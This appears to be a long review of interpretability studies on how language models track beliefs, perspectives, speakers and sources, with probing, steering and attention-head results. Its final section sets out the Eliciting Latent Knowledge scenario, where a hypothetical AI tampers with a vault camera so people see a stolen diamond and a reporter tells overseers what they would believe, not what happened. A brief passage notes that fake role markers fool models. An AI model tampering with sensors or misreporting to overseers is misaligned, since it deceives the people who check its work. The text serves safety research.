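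| Order of the belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First | 73.5% |
| Second | 44.6% |
| Third | 43.6% |
| Fourth | 20.0% |
| Fifth | 21.9% |

With extended reasoning, the average rose to 60.5% on fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order questions. Twenty human participants, who could not reread the stories, answered only 6.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly.

Even in this set, some questions have the same answer as a simpler question, such as what the last person named believes. Among questions above first order, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answered 64% and 56% of this kind correctly, but only about 10% of the rest. The second-order questions about colours are of the easier kind, which helps explain why the strongest models made no errors on them.

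You et al. also examined errors in these two models. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's would have been correct for a shorter chain of people. The researchers blocked attention from the question to one paragraph of the story at a time. For correct answers, blocking the paragraph with the deciding event reduced the answer's probability by a factor of more than 100,000 on average. For wrong answers that fitted a shorter chain, blocking that paragraph had almost no effect. Blocking the paragraph that determined the shorter chain's answer had the largest effect in 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3.

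In Steele, Wen and Han's terms, these models seem to retrieve an intact value from the wrong frame. This suggests that the weak step is selection rather than storage, although You and colleagues did not look for routers. They did find that information about each person moves to the last token directly from that person's name in the question, without passing through the other names. This could mean that the model never assembles the chain "Amy thinks Ben thinks", but they caution that their swaps do not rule out such a representation.

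### Is the router a form of entity binding?

Steele and colleagues argue that their router differs from entity binding. Entity binding finds a value by its entity, and the lookbacks in CausalToM find it by a character and an object. The router finds it by a context, such as a painting or a belief, regardless of which object the text describes. They also report that adding contexts did not reduce accuracy the way adding entities does, though they tested at most four contexts in these small models.

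In texts with two objects and two contexts, the activation for "the bowl in the painting" was close to a sum of one vector for the bowl and another for the painting. This sum accounted for 92% to 95% of the variation, and the two parts lay along nearly perpendicular directions. Steele and colleagues read this as evidence that context and entity are separate variables.

They are probably right, but a tag for "in the painting" would also fit Feng and Steinhardt's description of binding IDs well. The model also seems to go back to the original words when it needs a colour, as it does in a lookback. At the mention of one object, its own colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other object's, and this advantage vanished after about 16 sentences of filler.

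Different attention heads write the two colours to the output, which is a further argument for separate machinery. None of the eight heads that contributed most to the painted colour was among the top eight for the real colour. But these heads act after the perspective is chosen, and different heads can do interchangeable work, as they do for original and added objects in the box texts. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the router and entity binding are both cases of a more general mechanism.

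### Would Anna and Ben have different routers?

These texts name one believer for each object, so "belief" and "Anna's belief" always select the same value. If Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is red, and it is actually green, a router that selects only "belief" leaves both blue and red as candidates.

The model might have one router for Anna's belief and another for Ben's. The separate routers for past and present belief show that a model can distinguish two beliefs about the same cup this way. Alternatively, a general belief router might exclude "green", while a tag for the person, such as an ordering ID, selects "blue" or "red". The model could then reuse the tags it already has for people and containers and would not need a new router for each new character.

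An anchor about a plate could show whether the router includes the holder or selects only belief. Suppose the anchor asks what Anna thinks of the plate, and the original question asks what Ben thinks of the cup. If the swapped router includes the holder, the answer should change from "red" to "blue". If it selects only belief, the answer should remain "red", and changing it to "blue" should require a separate swap of the person's tag. Adding a third believer and changing the order in which the anchor introduces people would show whether the model selects Anna by name or by position.

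The test would need larger models than those used for the transfer between contexts, and more varied texts. Steele and colleagues varied the wording of their templates, and the results mostly held, but they did not test naturally written text. In an ordinary story, a character's belief may emerge over several pages from what she says, what she sees and what others say about her. A model would have to attach all of this to one holder before any router could select it.

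## The model's own view and another agent's view

In the texts about Anna's cup, "reality" is whatever the text describes. A language model also has knowledge from training, which may match neither the text nor a character's beliefs. For example, the 2026 World Cup final was held in New Jersey. Suppose a short story moves it to Chicago, and a character named James believes it is in Los Angeles. The final is then in Chicago within the story, in New Jersey according to what the model learned in training, and in Los Angeles according to James.

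The main studies each compare what someone believes with only one other thing. Studies that use invented stories compare it with what the text makes true, and studies that use real facts compare it with what the model learned in training. Both kinds of study call this other thing the model's own belief, so the term refers to the facts of the story in one and to the model's training knowledge in the other.

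### Probes for an oracle and a protagonist

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for both perspectives inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, using stories from BigToM. In one story, the protagonist, a barista named Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. After each story, the researchers added a statement about the pitcher and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They labelled the statement as true or false for Noor and for an "oracle", a spectator who knows everything that happens.

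| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | True for the oracle? | True for Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | oat milk | No | Yes |

A separate linear probe was trained on each attention head for each label. Probes on many heads beyond the earliest layers predicted the oracle's label accurately. On most heads, the probes for Noor's label did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

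The labels themselves explain much of this difference. The oracle's label depends only on the statement, so a head could supply it by registering which milk came last. Noor's label also depends on whether she saw the swap. Suppose a head carries two separate signals: s is 1 if she saw it, and m is 1 if the statement says "almond". A linear probe computes

score = a·s + b·m + c

and outputs "true" if the score is above zero. When Noor sees the swap, "almond" has to score higher than "oat", so b must be positive. When she misses it, "almond" has to score lower, so b must be negative. No value of b satisfies both conditions, so the probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. Heads that exceed 80% therefore probably carry a signal for the combination, although picking the best of many heads makes the scores look somewhat better than they are.

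The oracle's label marks only what is true in the story, and Mistral learned nothing about Noor's pitcher in training. The result therefore shows that the model separates Noor's perspective from the narrator's, but not that it separates Noor's beliefs from its own. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the label as the model's own belief, and a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), similarly reports evidence of a distinction between self and other.

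### Steering the answers

To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs while the model answered questions:

x' = x + ασθ

Here θ is a direction learned by a probe, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength of the shift. The table gives accuracy on questions about what the protagonist believes. "Both" is the share of scenarios where the model answered correctly for both versions of the story.

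| Model and direction | Protagonist sees the change | Protagonist misses it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true for the oracle" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

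Steering with the direction for the protagonist alone did not help, even though the direction came from heads in which a probe could read her belief. The direction that contrasts her view with the oracle's worked much better in Mistral. In DeepSeek, it improved answers about false beliefs but worsened those about true ones, and the share of scenarios with both answers right barely changed.

A direction learned from statements about belief also affected predictions of what the protagonist would do. When she had missed the change, Mistral's accuracy on these predictions rose from 30% to 40%. This modest gain suggests that the direction affects more than the wording of answers about belief.

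### How stable the protagonist's view is

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, using the residual stream. Even in Pythia-70M, with only 70 million parameters, probes recovered the oracle's label with 95% accuracy, which supports the suspicion that a simple cue is enough. Probes for the protagonist's label were less accurate, reaching about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning on instructions and human feedback raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B but made little difference in Llama-2-70B.

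They then changed the prompts in four ways that should not alter what the protagonist believes:

- Adding ten random tokens before the statement about the pitcher generally reduced probe accuracy for the protagonist.
- Adding a second statement taken from a different story reduced it in every model.
- Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story was meant to help, but generally reduced accuracy too.
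- Stating what the protagonist believed at the start raised it. When she misses the change, this sentence gives away the answer.

The oracle's label survived these changes well, with accuracy of around 95% even after the misleading statement.

As a control, the researchers trained probes on shuffled labels, and these probes performed at chance. This shows that the original probes were not simply memorising examples, but they could still have relied on a superficial cue rather than a belief, because shuffling also destroys any link between the labels and such a cue.

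Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models with a single vector per layer, the average difference between activations on desired and undesired completions. The share of scenarios in which the model got both answers right rose from 47% to 91% in Llama-2-13B-chat and from 78% to 95% in Llama-2-70B. Unlike the steering of DeepSeek, this improved answers about both true and false beliefs. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But a vector built this way might also encode whether an answer is correct, which would help with both kinds of story.

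### Noor, or whoever the story is about?

The statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" doesn't name a believer, so only Noor's role in the story indicates that her view matters. The coworker who swaps the milk also has a belief about the pitcher, but the probes have no label for it. The probes could therefore have found either a tag for Noor or a more general mark for "true as far as the main character knows".

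Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, came closer to separating these possibilities. They made 1,296 pairs of short videos and texts in which two agents move between three rooms, and an agent who closes a door can no longer see past it. The data record what each agent can see. But to probe models that process video, they again used labels only for the protagonist and an all-knowing observer, so the results don't show whether these models keep the two agents' beliefs apart.

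A network can keep separate representations for several agents if its training rewards this. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained small transformers to predict the behaviour of simple automata that respond to each other. An ideal predictor would maintain probabilities for each automaton's hidden state. If the first automaton has R states and the second has S states and X possible actions, a joint table needs RSX − 1 numbers, while two separate tables need only R + SX − 2 in total. When R, S and X are all 3, the joint table needs 26 numbers and the separate tables need 10.

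Linear probes recovered both sets of probabilities almost perfectly from separate subspaces. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the part of the activations for one automaton with the same part from a different history, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the ideal predictions for the altered probabilities. Some of the other processes they tried could not be steered as effectively.

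These "beliefs" are the network's estimates of each automaton's state, not what one automaton thinks about the other. The network is also trained on the same automata throughout, so it can reserve a subspace for each. A language model has to handle new characters in every text, so it needs a tag it can assign as it reads. The best evidence for such a tag comes from Prakash and colleagues, who changed a model's answers about named characters by swapping the characters' ordering IDs.

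To test the probes directly, a researcher could add a second barista, Sam, who sees the swap that Noor misses, and label each statement by whether Noor believes it and whether Sam does. The researcher would then rewrite the story with Sam as the protagonist. If a probe trained on Noor's beliefs now predicts Sam's, it tracks the protagonist's beliefs. If it still predicts Noor's, it tracks something tied to her. The researcher would also have to vary which character appears first, since the probe might otherwise be tracking only the first character mentioned.

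### Belief heads

*Mechanist* compares attributed beliefs with facts from training. Two prompts give James's false belief about where the World Cup final is held. One continues "In reality, the final is held in" and the other continues "James thinks the final is held in". The model counts as correct if it gives the right venue a higher probability than the wrong one. The paper calls the factual answer the model's "personal belief", meaning only that the model gives the fact from training despite the conflicting belief in the prompt.

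To find the heads that matter for each question, the AI agents that ran the study scored every parameter θᵢ by

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(right answer) / ∂θᵢ)²

A high score means a small change to the parameter would strongly affect the probability of the right answer. The agents combined these scores for each attention head and set the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero.

In Pythia-1B, this search found the four heads whose removal affects belief and fact differently: L4.H1 (head 1 in layer 4) for answers about the belief, and L7.H5, L9.H1 and L12.H1 for answers about the facts. Removing random heads had little effect, and removing either set barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary text.

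The Pythia developers released versions of their models saved during training, so the agents could also trace when these abilities appeared. Pythia-1B was already good at reporting attributed beliefs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Its ability to give the fact despite a conflicting belief appeared later and improved more gradually. As each ability improved, removing the heads that supported it had a larger effect.

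The model seems to learn to represent other people's beliefs before it learns to keep them from affecting its own factual answers, but copying is a simpler explanation. Los Angeles is the only venue in the prompt, and the belief question nearly repeats the sentence that contains it, so a model can answer by copying. L4.H1 may therefore be a head for repeating earlier text, and the other three heads may help suppress repetition when the model has to supply a fact. That would also explain why the model answered the belief questions perfectly when those three were removed. Comparing these results with prompts that only require repeating a sentence would show whether L4.H1 does anything specific to belief.

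The agents also found attention heads for attributed belief in OLMo and Qwen2.5 models. The ability to state the fact was often spread across more heads, about 25 in Pythia-2.8B.

Amplifying the heads also improved answers. A probe first classified the question in the prompt, and the program then amplified the heads corresponding to that kind of question. Accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. Telling the model in words which answer to give raised accuracy by at most 3.1 points. Whether or not these heads represent belief, the models evidently had some of the information they needed but did not always use it.

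### Two opposite errors

A model asked where the final really is may answer "Los Angeles" because James believes it is there. Psychologists call this altercentric interference, in which another person's belief distorts one's own judgement. A model asked what James believes may instead answer "New Jersey". This is egocentric interference, in which one's own knowledge displaces the other person's belief. The table gives accuracy on the questions in *Mechanist*, so a low score in the third column indicates altercentric interference and a low score in the fourth indicates egocentric interference.

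| Model | Fact, no belief mentioned | Fact, despite a conflicting belief | The stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 88% | 85% | 46% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 96% | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The last three models almost never let James's belief affect their answers about reality, but they often failed to report that belief. Their scores are not comparable with the small models' scores because they answered multiple-choice stress tests, whereas the small models only had to prefer one continuation to another, a task that makes copying easy. GPT-5.4 is not worse than Qwen2.5-3B at understanding James.

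Models also make the egocentric error when people make statements about themselves. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark with separate tasks for facts, knowledge and belief. Some tasks concern the user's beliefs, and others concern those of Mary or James. In one task, a user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true, but even capable models were more likely to answer no when X was false.

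*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated this task with ten openly available models, 1,000 claims and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims than for true ones, presumably because doubting a false claim agrees with the facts.

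They attribute the errors to "task confusion", where the model checks whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. Models answered 25.1% of the questions about false claims correctly when they checked the facts in their written reasoning, and 75.8% when they did not. Instructions also had a large effect. The figures below are for false claims, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

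| Instruction about checking the facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check | 37.2% |
| The model may check | 56.8% |
| The model must not check | 80.7% |

The models could therefore report many of the beliefs they had previously denied. However, "yes" is the right answer to every question in this task, so an instruction that made a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question would also raise its score. Nguyen and Salim addressed this problem in a separate experiment by reducing the model's attention to the claim while it answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on beliefs in false claims from 59% to 71%. When they asked whether the same claims were true, a question whose right answer was "no", accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. The method had smaller or mixed effects in the other nine models.

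*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* found that models default to reality when a question names no perspective, which is consistent with task confusion. In both cases, the model has the believed value available but selects the real one. The newer models that You and colleagues tested also made errors on first-order beliefs, but those models had to infer the beliefs from long stories, so their errors may have a different cause.

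### When a representation counts as a belief

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding when a representation inside a language model is the model's own belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Some sceptics argue that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that tracking the truth may help a model predict text well, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction and still produced minds that track some truths.

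**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. If it isn't, it can't help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can measure accuracy only on settled facts, where "true" coincides with other properties, such as "believed by most Westerners". False-belief stories help by separating what is true from what Noor believes, but a highly accurate oracle probe could still be detecting what a well-informed reader would believe rather than what is true in the story.

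**Coherence** requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. Even so, coherence cannot distinguish the model's view from a character's. Noor's beliefs about the pitcher are as consistent as the facts, so a probe that read only her beliefs could also meet this requirement.

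**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. The protagonist probes do poorly on this criterion, since ten random tokens were enough to disturb them. Probes for truth can also depend on format. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a probe trained on plain text separated true from false statements in a chat format at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, but performed at chance at layers 24 to 30. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as the most practical of their criteria. A model might track the truth differently for each subject, but researchers could then hardly use its representations to find out what it believes about a new subject.

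**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. For example, a model that represents umbrellas as keeping people dry should recommend one for a walk in the rain. If researchers push that representation towards "false", the recommendation should get worse. The steering experiments provide some evidence of use, especially where a direction learned from belief statements changed predictions about actions. But steering with the direction for the protagonist alone had almost no effect, so a model doesn't necessarily use a representation that can be decoded accurately.

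Of the four, use seems best suited to distinguishing a model's own view from one it attributes to someone else. If the model's own view is that the pitcher contains almond milk, that view should affect everything it says about the pitcher, while Noor's belief that it contains oat milk should affect only what the model says about Noor. Suppose a customer with a nut allergy orders a cappuccino. Changing the model's own representation should change its answer about whether the drink is safe, and changing its representation of Noor's belief should change its prediction of what she will tell the customer. If either change altered both answers, the model would not be keeping the two views separate in the way its advice requires.

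## Speakers and sources: what is kept about who said what

Noor may believe that the pitcher contains oat milk and still tell the customer that it contains almond milk. Written out, these are two different claims about her:

Thinks(Noor, Contains(pitcher, oat milk))

Says(Noor, Contains(pitcher, almond milk))

A model that tags "almond milk" with its speaker, Noor, has recorded where the claim came from, but not that she or anyone else believes it. She might be lying or reading a label aloud. Probes that transfer well between belief and reported speech, as Steele and colleagues' did, could confuse the two.

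### Two codes on one token

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single token can carry information about more than one entity. They wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters in four sentences each. Every description implies one of 15 traits, such as patient or ambitious. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activations at the full stop of each sentence, at layer 45 of 64.

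An ordinary linear probe assumes that a trait has the same direction wherever it appears. Their multi-slot probe learns several sets of directions, which they call slots. They are codes for traits and have nothing to do with the value slot, so "code" is the clearer word here. For character e at token t, the probe predicts the trait with

p(e, t) = softmax( Σ α_k(e, t) · W_kᵀ h_t )

where h_t is the activation, W_k contains code k's directions for the 15 traits, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The weights α_k, which the probe also computes from h_t, determine how much each code counts. At a full stop in Bob's description, the probe has to name Alice's trait as well as Bob's, and it can use a different code for each.

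With one code, the probe got 29.7% of all predictions right, compared with about 7% for guessing. Two codes raised this to 47.0%, and four raised it to 56.3%. The probe was almost perfect on the current character and good on the one just before. It did much worse on earlier characters, except the first.

One code specialised in the current entity and another in the previous entity. Their weights were almost uncorrelated (r = .11), so knowing the direction for "this character is patient" barely helps predict the direction for "the previous character was patient". A probe trained only on current characters would therefore miss most of what the same token encodes about the previous one.

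### What the model uses each code for

To test whether the model uses these codes, Bogdan and Lindsey gave it short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." For most questions, they swapped in activations from a list with different names or traits. A swap at Alice's tokens changes her current-entity code, and a swap at Bob's tokens changes her prior-entity code. For the question about opposite traits, they added a direction instead, because a swap would also have carried over any conflict the model had already detected.

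| Question | Changing the current-entity code | Changing the prior-entity code |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Shifts the answer | Shifts the answer |
| Do any neighbours in the list have opposite traits? | No clear effect | Shifts the answer |
| Is anyone tall? | Shifts the answer | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Shifts the answer | No effect |

The prior-entity code helps the model relate neighbouring entities. To find who came after Alice, the model can search for a token that carries "the previous character was Alice", which leads it to Bob. Swapping the keys at Bob's tokens had a larger effect than swapping the values, as expected if attention uses this code to find him.

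A probe can also read "the previous character was tall" from Bob's tokens. But the model uses Alice's own tokens, not Bob's, to answer whether anyone is tall or who is tall.

### Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food

Usually this limit does no harm, because Alice's own tokens are still available. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore looked for sentences that leave the model no such alternative, and used pairs like this one:

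"Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks."

Suppose Alice prepares and Bob consumes food, while Bob prepares drinks. The model cannot link either Alice's preparing or Bob's consuming to food until it reaches the word "food", so it has to store both bindings on that token or one soon after. A model that stores only one of the two bindings for each object and guesses the other will be right 75% of the time, so a score of 75% or lower is not evidence that a model stores both.

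Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, also regularly made errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can carry its own binding. The difficulty therefore comes from the sentence structure, not the number of facts.

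Nobody outside the companies can inspect the activations of the two successful models, so how they do it is unknown. They might merge "Alice" and "prepares" into a single vector, or spread the two bindings over neighbouring tokens. The test also required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing first can remove the problem by restating the facts as separate sentences.

Claims can take the same form, as in "Anna asserts, and Ben denies, that the cup is blue," where two speakers take opposite positions on one proposition. Bogdan and Lindsey did not test such sentences, but a model that confuses who prepares the food could plausibly confuse who denied the claim.

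### This speaker and the other speaker

In another version of the experiment, the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The current-entity and prior-entity codes appeared again, along with a code that held the traits of characters from the current speaker's own earlier turns, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. No code always stood for the user or always for the assistant. The results hardly changed when the two speakers described themselves instead of invented characters.

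The speakers alternated strictly, so a speaker's earlier turns were always an even number of turns back. No such code was clearly visible when the user described every character, which suggests that the speaker matters and not only the distance. Conversations in which one speaker takes two turns in a row would test this better. Bogdan and Lindsey also report that the additional codes vary between model families, but the current and prior codes appeared in every model they examined.

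Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, then computed vectors for 171 emotions from each speaker's turns. The vector for the assistant's anger during its own turn was very similar to the one for the human's anger during the human's turn. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion were also similar across human and assistant turns. But the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names made little difference. The two studies share an author, Jack Lindsey, but used different models and different kinds of content.

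Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of what each character feels, even while the character hides it or talks about something else. This comes close to separating what a speaker says from what is true of the speaker. Their probe identified hidden emotions in 76% of held-out dialogues, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most contained little discernible emotion, so they doubt that it had found a general representation. They did find that the model retrieved a person's emotion when the text mentioned that person again. The emotion then became active in the later layers, much as a lookback fetches a payload.

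### A mark for the model's own messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, reached a result that seems to conflict with this. They put the same text into a conversation as an assistant message, a user message or a system message, which normally contains the developer's instructions. If the model marks its own messages, the activation at each token should be roughly

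h ≈ c + u for an assistant message, and h ≈ c for the others

where c is the content and u is the mark. Of 25 models with openly available weights, 13 set the assistant version apart in this way. Seven of these could also recognise the message as their own. Asked who wrote it, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 77% for the assistant version and at most 7% for the other two.

They then edited six of the seven models, one of them in two modes. In each layer, they replaced the values along eight directions with those from the same text presented as a user message. With this edit, the models almost never claimed the message as their own. The reverse edit made them claim a user's message, though the effect varied widely in strength. In some models, the edits also changed who acted as the setter in a number-guessing game that includes no questions about who wrote a message. The text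 did not have to be the model's own writing, so the mark records the role that the chat format assigns.

These findings are compatible with those of Bogdan and Lindsey, who looked for separate sets of directions for traits. A mark added regardless of what the message is about would not appear as a new set of directions. A model could store a character's trait relative to the current speaker and separately mark the message as its own. Twelve of the 25 models showed no mark, so differences between models may also matter.

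The user and system versions stayed close together, so the mark would not be enough to tell several other people apart in a conversation history with many users. The mark may also cover more than the assistant's own voice. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that personas a model adopts in roleplay keep a core of features associated with the assistant, while characters in stories it writes lack them.

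A model can also misidentify the speaker from the start. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes tracking roles by the markers around a message from tracking them by the message's style and meaning. A short instruction, for example, looks like a user's message wherever it appears. Fake content combined with fake markers generally fools models.

### Sources met in training

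When a prompt names a source, the name stays in the context, where the model can attend to it. A source that appeared only in the training data is no longer available when the model answers a question, so any link between that source and its claim has to be stored in the weights.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models learn which sources to rely on. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and used two random strings as source tags. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that, according to the source "qwerty", xyz is Cleopatra. The experiment had two stages:

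1. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on definitions and on questions with answers, as separate documents. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did.
2. They fine-tuned it on new definitions with both tags, without any questions.

The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded this. Some of the effect may come from discounting definitions with the unreliable tag rather than favoring those with the reliable one. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

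They suggest that the first stage changes how the model learns. For definitions with the reliable tag, the gradient was better aligned with the gradient for questions about the same person. A training step on such a definition therefore also improves the model's answers to those questions.

The source of a claim can affect how well a model learns it without the model remembering the source. When definitions followed the usual order of tag, alias and name, the source affected learning, but a linear probe could not identify which tag had introduced an alias. The probe could do so when the alias came before the tag.

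Later work by the same lead author shows that weights can hold some information about a claim's origin. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on data about six sets of people, one set after another. Linear probes distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy. But when every person appeared in two training stages, with different questions in each, probes could identify the stage that contained a particular question only about 60% of the time (chance is 50%). Tracking who made a particular claim would require this more specific kind of information.

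### The same source in the prompt and in training

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) shows that training a model on documents labelled as false can fail to teach it that their claims are false. One set of documents reports that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, with clear statements before and after the text that none of it is true. Models easily follow such labels in the prompt, but after fine-tuning on labelled documents, Qwen3-8B identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

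Penman then trained a module that alters the gradients during fine-tuning. With it, the model flagged the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, although these documents had no labels. Another version taught the model to attribute the claims to a safety evaluation by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Weights can therefore store a claim together with its source, but ordinary fine-tuning seldom stores the source.

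The random tags may have worked better than Penman's labels because the first stage included questions whose answers depended on the tags. The two experiments also measured different things. A model could learn claims from a bad source slightly less well, as Pythia did, and still never mention the source.

A model can omit the source of a claim even when the source is in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B false facts in a tagged part of its prompt. When the original model used such a fact, its responses almost always cited the prompt. They then fine-tuned it on documents about 10,000 other false facts, with the tag before each document containing the relevant fact. On simple questions about new facts, the share of responses that followed the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%, so the model usually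 presented the claim as its own knowledge.

A prompt can also state how reliable a source is, and models differ in how much this affects their answers. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source recommended a wrong answer. When the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, a measure of how often the model followed it rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for a Gemma model and from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model. Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high stated accuracy at similar rates. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that a Gemma and a Qwen model shifted towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%.

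When a prompt names a well-known news outlet, the model's information about the outlet's reputation comes from its weights. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process images and text store such reputations for eight outlets, and that these correlate with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news media. A model that relies on the wrong outlet may have estimated its reliability incorrectly, or may have estimated it correctly but not used the estimate. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that measures these two failures separately.

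## The human simulator: reading a person's belief in place of the model's own

The people who label a model's training data are also a source of claims, although no prompt mentions them. If they are mistaken or cannot check an answer, a model trained on their labels may learn to give the answers they would give, even when its activations contain better information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault.

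An AI operates the vault's security devices. Part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people like best. Some actions would keep the diamond safe, while others would lose it but tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows it on its pedestal. People who see only the footage would like both equally.

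The predictor's activations may contain information about the tampering. Developers therefore train a reporter, an added part that reads these activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can label only the cases in which they are confident of the answer, and two kinds of reporter would fit those labels:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
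- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

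Only the hidden theft separates the two reporters, and people would label it wrongly or not at all. The argument that training might produce the human simulator has four steps:

1. The predictor represents what has happened to the diamond.
2. It also represents what a person would conclude, or the reporter can compute this.
3. The labels come from people.
4. Both reporters therefore fit the labels, and training may favour either.

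### Does the predictor know about the theft?

Christiano and colleagues argue that a system trained only to predict footage can also represent the events behind it. In their example, the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond after a complicated series of actions, which it could hardly do without representing that one of those actions disables the camera. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs of it. One is a feature of the computation that reliably correlates with a fact and improves the predictions because of that correlation.

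This reply is more convincing about the tampering than about the diamond. If a fake screen permanently hides the pedestal, the predictor can forecast the footage perfectly without representing whether the diamond is still there. It needs that information only if the theft might become visible later, for example if the screen could rip.

### Is simulating a person too much work?

A human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning, while a direct translator only has to look up a fact, so training that favors simple solutions might produce the direct translator on its own. But a predictor already needs some model of people if the world it predicts contains them, and the reporter could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues also argue that even a human simulator that has to model people from scratch may be simpler than a direct translator, because the complexity of a person's reasoning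 is fixed while translation gets harder as the predictor gets more complex.

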